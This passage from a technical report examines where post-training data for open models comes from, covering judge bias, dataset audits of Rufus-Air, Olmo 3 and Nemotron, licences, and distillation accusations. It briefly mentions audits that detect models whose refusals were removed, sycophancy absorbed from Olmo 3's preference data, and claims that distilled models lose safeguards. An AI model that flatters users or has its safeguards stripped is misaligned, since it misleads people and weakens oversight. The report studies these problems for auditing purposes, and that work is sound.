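The team also ran Petri 2.0 on the local models, and Petri's "concerning" score separated the ordinary models from the altered ones almost perfectly. In a larger trial, the team used the 122B Qwen model to compare two open-weight families on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis 27B failed severely in 15.3% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 22.8%, although Gemma had fewer severe failures in the language category.

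Nobody compared these scores with human ratings, so the 10% figure only measures agreement with another model. The models in the validation tests were also all from the Qwen3.5 family, a situation in which Goel and colleagues would expect a judge to be lenient. Removing a model's refusals is a crude change, so an audit that detects it could still miss a modest rise in sycophancy like the one in Olmo 3.

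### A procedure for developers

Tasks that need no judge are the best place to start. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a post-training recipe built on public data and reports 20 benchmark results. Eighteen are the share of tasks the model got right on its first attempt, and only two are win rates. The model beat the official version of GLM-4.5-Air on every benchmark except creative writing, where its win rate was 53.0% against 60.3%. Some behaviour tests, such as the multiple-choice sycophancy test used on Olmo 3, need no judge either.

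For everything else, the judge should come from outside the family of every teacher, and preferably not share a teacher with them. A developer can check for hidden similarity by training two small students on different teachers' answers and calculating the leakage score, with a third judge to detect preferences that the other two share. The developer should show the judge each pair in both orders and correct the final scores for length and formatting. For safety, the SimpleAudit results support using a judge with at least 35 billion parameters. The developer should use the same scenarios, auditor and judge for every student, run each audit about ten times, and report severe failures separately from the average.

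People then need to label a random sample of the same comparisons. With 300 labels, the 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about six points. The judge's verdicts on the remaining comparisons can narrow it:

$$\hat w=\bar h-\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{sample}}-\bar g_{\text{all}}).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the win rate according to people, $\bar g$ is the win rate according to the judge on either the sample or all comparisons, and $\lambda$ reflects how closely people and the judge agree. Suppose people prefer the new student in 53% of the sample, while the judge prefers it in 59% of the sample and 56% of all comparisons. If the judge and people agree on 65% of pairs, $\lambda$ is about 0.3 and the estimate is 52.1%. The judge's general bias towards the new student cancels out.

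The savings are modest, though. If each student wins about half the time, a judge that agrees with people on 65% of pairs reduces the human labels needed by only 9%. At 85% agreement, it reduces them by about half. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce them by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

The pairs that people check have to be a random sample. If people saw only the pairs on which the judges disagree, they would miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

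## Tracing the data back to closed models and people

A developer has to trace where each part of a student model's data came from, because the student can pick up behaviors from every model that helped write that data, and the judge that grades the student should ideally share none of its teachers.

### How to audit a dataset

An auditor first splits the dataset into the collections it was built from, and splits each collection into prompts, responses, labels and filters. For each part, the auditor records which model or group of people supplied it and which document supports the entry. If a model wrote the responses, the auditor then looks for what its developer trained it on. If the prompts came from an older dataset, that dataset needs an audit too.

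If no document gives the answer, the entry is "unknown", not "none". Suppose closed models wrote 5% of a dataset, open-weight models wrote 60%, and nobody recorded who wrote the other 35%. The closed share could be anything from 5% to 40%. The auditor should calculate such shares in tokens as well as examples. Chang and colleagues report that in the SFT data for Amazon's Rufus-Air model, general tool use makes up 39.6% of the examples but 14.2% of the tokens used for training. Mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples and 29.4% of the tokens.

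Filters belong in the audit because a model that only decides which answers to keep still influences the student. If a filter keeps a share $p$ of the answers from a model $\pi$, the kept answers follow the distribution $q(y)=\pi(y)/p$, and the distance between the two distributions is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_{y\ \text{kept}}q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}=\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

A filter that keeps half the answers therefore adds 1 bit of information per kept answer. A judge that picks the best of 200 answers, as in ALMA, adds at most 7.6 bits. An answer of 400 tokens contains 200 bits if each token contributes half a bit, so a closed model that writes the responses can influence the student much more than one that selects them. This fits the preference leakage results, where judges that had only labelled pairs favoured their students much less than judges that had written the answers.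 Small signals can still add up if they consistently favour the same trait, as happened with sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data.

Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators often don't choose the values they apply, because a project manager or client decides what counts as a good answer. An audit should therefore record who wrote the annotation guidelines as well as who labelled the data.

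### Rufus-Air: 17 public datasets

Rufus-Air, published in September 2026, is a useful test case because it documents its sources unusually well. It starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its SFT data consist of 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. It commissioned no new human annotation and kept the existing answers unchanged instead of generating new ones with its own teacher model.

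Teacher models from other developers had generated most of those answers. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, each contributed to at least four of the datasets. Versions of Qwen3 contributed to four, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, to three. Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of three models used to generate a large tool-use dataset. Mixtral, older DeepSeek models and the 32-billion-parameter AM-Thinking contributed less.

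For the other five datasets, Chang and colleagues list where the problems or conversations came from but not which model wrote the answers. One of these datasets derives from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, so it may well contain text from a closed model. Another consists of "distilled" solutions to software problems, but they don't name the teacher model. The datasets' original documentation might fill some of these gaps.

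Later stages used RL, mostly with programs that checked the results, but models still did much of the preparation. GPT-OSS-120B attempted the reasoning and coding problems, and the team dropped those it never solved. Qwen3-235B wrote instructions with several constraints, along with the code to check them. Qwen3-32B graded answers to questions that required web searches.

The results compare well with Z.ai's own post-trained version of the same base model:

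| Benchmark | Official GLM-4.5-Air | Rufus-Air after SFT | Finished Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.0 | 88.3 | 95.4 |
| IFBench (less familiar precise instructions) | 33.6 | 57.8 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 84.2 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (expert-written science questions) | 73.9 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 50.6 | – | 65.6 |
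| BrowseComp (persistent web search) | 22.7 | – | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 55.0 | – | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 60.3 | – | 53.0 |

Both models start from the same base, so the differences come from post-training. SFT on public data was enough to beat the official model on instruction following and mathematics, though not on science. Part of the lead is probably due to timing, since the Amazon team could use teachers and datasets that appeared after Z.ai finished its model.

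This is strong evidence on the performance test, but the published results provide little evidence about behaviour. None of the 20 benchmark results measures refusals, jailbreaks or sycophancy, even though the last training stage was partly meant to make answers harmless. The evaluation also relied on closed models. Claude Sonnet 4 graded Arena-Hard, and Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the customer in the customer-service tests. The choice of simulated customer alone could change a score in those tests by up to 23.7 points.

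### The people behind an open reward model

The last stage of Rufus-Air's training shows why an audit has to go back more than one step. The model answered 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, and an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the answers, with a penalty for long ones. The win rate rose from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing and from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts. The team did not use the human labels that come with HH-RLHF, so at first sight this stage used human prompts and an open-weight judge, with no human or closed-model labels.

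But the judge learned from both. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained it and seven other reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million in public datasets. In the first stage, people checked a small set of "gold" pairs. A group of language models then labelled similar pairs, using some of the human-checked ones as examples in the prompt. In the second stage, the researchers used reward models trained on these pairs, with some help from language models, to choose which of the remaining public pairs to keep and which labels to reverse.

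Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, did the human labelling. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. The language models that labelled further pairs included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, alongside open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.

Labels counted as human may also draw on model output. Annotators could consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini or Grok before deciding, and Liu and colleagues still count the result as human annotation because a person made the final judgement. In one of their main comparisons, language models guided by human-checked examples reproduced 93% of the gold labels on objective questions, while people working without such tools reproduced 81%. Since annotators could use language models to produce the gold labels, the comparison may favour labels that agree with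 those models.

The 8-billion-parameter version of the resulting judge agreed with people 70.6% of the time on PPE's set of real human choices, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o. Careful checking of the data also mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial set brought almost no improvement, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

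Rufus-Air needed no new human labels because a few people had already made about 100,000 judgements, and closed models had helped extend them to millions of pairs. Any developer who uses this reward model relies on the same labels without paying for them, and usually without knowing about them.

### Olmo 3: open data with closed steps

Olmo 3's data are public, so an audit can measure some of these contributions. The SFT data for the 7B Think model contain 2.27 million examples. QwQ-32B wrote the reasoning and answers for about 78% of them, including most of the mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following. DeepSeek-R1 wrote another 12%, covering chat, safety and multilingual prompts. Nearly all the rest came with finished answers from two public collections. No closed model appears to have written a substantial part of the answers in this dataset.

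Closed models did contribute in less visible ways. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases for about 467,000 coding examples, and the team kept only the solutions that passed. In the RL stage, GPT-4.1 rewrote some chat prompts and extracted reference answers. Qwen 3 32B then graded the model against those answers.

The Instruct version depends on closed models much more directly. Its SFT data include 227,579 examples of tool use, about 11% of the total. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote most of these in full, inventing the user, the tools' output and the assistant's replies. In a smaller number, real tools were used, by GPT-4.1-mini to search the scientific literature or by GPT-5 to search the web. The 11% is a lower limit on the closed models' share, because it leaves out the updated answers from GPT-4.1. Those can't be counted from the published breakdown, which groups prompts by collection and not by the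 model that answered them.

An audit of the Instruct data alone would also miss part of the model's training history. The team trained Instruct starting from the Think model after SFT, which in a trial raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Instruct therefore learned from the 2.27 million Think examples too, and through them from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Its preference data add responses from Qwen 3 and judgments from a GPT model.

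Data from Olmo 3 have since been used to train other models. About a tenth of the RL coding problems for Amazon's Rufus-Air, 3,109 of 29,405, came from Olmo 3's collections. The Olmo team had models write test cases for many of its RL coding problems. If a GPT model wrote some of the tests that Amazon reused, a closed model's tests helped determine which of Rufus-Air's programs earned a reward, even though the Amazon team never queried that model for this purpose.

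### What Olmo's filters remove

The Olmo team filtered the SFT data for signs of where the examples came from, dropping those that mentioned other AI developers or their models' knowledge cut-off dates, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. It also dropped data with non-commercial or unclear licences. In the preference data, the team checked only the chosen responses for other models' names, since a flawed rejected response can still provide a useful contrast.

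These filters are meant to keep Olmo from introducing itself as Qwen. But they remove only the visible signs of a teacher, and traits such as sycophancy can still get through. They also make later audits harder, because a student that always gives its own name correctly may still have learned almost everything from another model.

### Nemotron and the share of synthetic data

A model trained mostly on synthetic data can still depend on people. NVIDIA's June 2024 technical report on Nemotron-4 340B says that models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. NVIDIA used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, to generate many of the prompts and the first round of responses. It then trained an intermediate model on this data and used it to generate better responses for the next round.

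People wrote or labelled only about 20,000 examples, or 2% of the data, but half of these were preference data that trained the reward model, which helped to select and rank the synthetic responses. The human data therefore affected much of the synthetic data too. ALMA's 9,000 human-labelled examples have a similar role.

NVIDIA had built its alignment data largely with its own models, but it later published data written by Chinese reasoning models, probably because few other open-weight models showed their reasoning at the time. According to Chang and colleagues, its large post-training dataset from July 2025 contains solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and critiques by QwQ-32B. Some of the prompts come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and others come from programming contests.

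The table summarises the five recipes.

| Recipe | Prompts | Responses | Labels and rewards | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | mostly models, starting with Mixtral | Mixtral, then NVIDIA's own models | reward model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples | how Mistral aligned Mixtral |
| NVIDIA post-training dataset (2025) | chatbot users, programming contests | DeepSeek-R1 | critiques by QwQ-32B | how DeepSeek and Alibaba aligned the teachers |
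| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | public collections, including chatbot users | QwQ-32B (78%), DeepSeek-R1 | tests by GPT-4.1, Qwen 3 pairs, programs, a Qwen 3 judge | how DeepSeek and Alibaba aligned the teachers |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | public collections, GPT models for tool use | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and others, on top of Think's data | Qwen 3 pairs, a GPT judge, programs, a Qwen 3 judge | share of answers from GPT-4.1 |
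| Rufus-Air (2026) | 17 public datasets, model-written tasks | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3, Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS and others | programs, Qwen judges, the Skywork reward model | who wrote the answers in five datasets, and how the teachers were aligned |

### What the teachers learned from

Nearly every row is missing the model's alignment data. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish their models' weights and describe their methods in general terms, but they don't release this data, which almost certainly includes human labels and may include answers from closed models. GPT-OSS differs because its developer, OpenAI, also makes closed models. Developers who train on GPT-OSS output have OpenAI's permission, but they can't tell how much OpenAI's closed models contributed to it.

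In 2026, American companies and government agencies made public accusations about distillation, which here means training a model on a stronger model's output. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method that leading companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but said the three companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people can use Claude.

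On September 8, an advisory from the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

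If the figures are right, the amount of data is large enough to matter. Sixteen million exchanges is almost twice the number of SFT examples in Rufus-Air, and Alpaca was trained on only 52,000. But the accusations come from competitors and a government with a stake, and the figures cover what the accounts collected, not what the companies trained on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation.

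The accusations are even less informative about particular teachers. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and Kimi-K2 that July, and an accusation from 2026 doesn't show that either model learned from Claude. Anthropic's February statement also didn't name Alibaba, whose models wrote most of Olmo 3's reasoning data. The right audit entry for all these teachers' closed-model ancestry is still "unknown", although the accusations make some such ancestry more likely.

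Blocking accounts wouldn't necessarily keep closed-model text out of future models' training data. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes purchases of conversations from third parties as much harder to stop than direct extraction. A company that buys users' chat logs doesn't need an account with the closed model's owner. Closed-model text can also spread for free through conversations that users chose to post, as with the ShareGPT material in Rufus-Air's data.

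Anthropic also argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This probably depends on what the distiller asks the original model. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues trained picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, but a company that collects only answers about coding and mathematics would give its model few refusals to imitate.

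### Models that give the wrong name

People often take a model's mistakes about its own identity as evidence of distillation. In December 2024, for example, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers could explain this, but so could ordinary pretraining. The web has contained many ChatGPT transcripts since 2022, and a model can learn from them that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT.

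A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Developers can also filter out other names, as the Olmo team did, so a correct name is hardly any evidence against it. Writing style may be more informative, since a small classifier in the preference leakage study could usually tell which student had written an answer. But that test had only three candidates, all trained by the researchers. An outsider examining QwQ-32B has no version trained without closed-model data for comparison.

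### Terms of use and licences

The legal position is clearer for the first generation than for later ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. These terms bind the customers who accepted them, but someone who downloads a public dataset containing the output has usually not agreed to them. It is unsettled whether the closed model's owner has any other claim against that person. This uncertainty is a risk for anyone who builds a commercial product on Olmo 3's tool-use data, for example, even though the Allen Institute published the data openly.

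The most widely used open-weight teachers have much looser terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed people to train other models on its output. QwQ-32B, the open-weight Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS use the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on the use of output. Kimi-K2's licence is a version of MIT that requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

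Older teacher models can have more restrictive licences. Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, prohibits using its output to improve any language model outside the Llama 3 family. Xu and colleagues could therefore train Llama-3-8B on their Magpie data, which Llama 3 had written, but training a Qwen model on the same data might break the licence. Meta dropped this rule for Llama 3.1 three months later, but now requires developers who distribute a model trained on Llama's output to start the model's name with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 treat a model trained to imitate Gemma's output as a derivative of Gemma, so Google's usage restrictions also apply to it.

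A dataset can also have stricter terms than the model that wrote it. Of Rufus-Air's 17 datasets, seven use the Apache 2.0 licence, six use CC BY 4.0, which requires attribution, and three use MIT. The last one, written by AM-Thinking, is for non-commercial research only, although the model has an Apache 2.0 licence. The Olmo team's rule against non-commercial data would have excluded it. A company following Amazon's recipe for a product would need permission to use this dataset or would have to replace it, perhaps by running the Apache-licensed model on its own prompts.

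None of these licences can establish where the data originally came from. When DeepSeek permits training on R1's output, it gives up its own claims, but it can't waive the rights of anyone whose data went into R1. Nor does it promise that R1 learned nothing from a closed model. A developer can therefore comply with every licence in the chain and still be unable to show that the data are independent of closed models.
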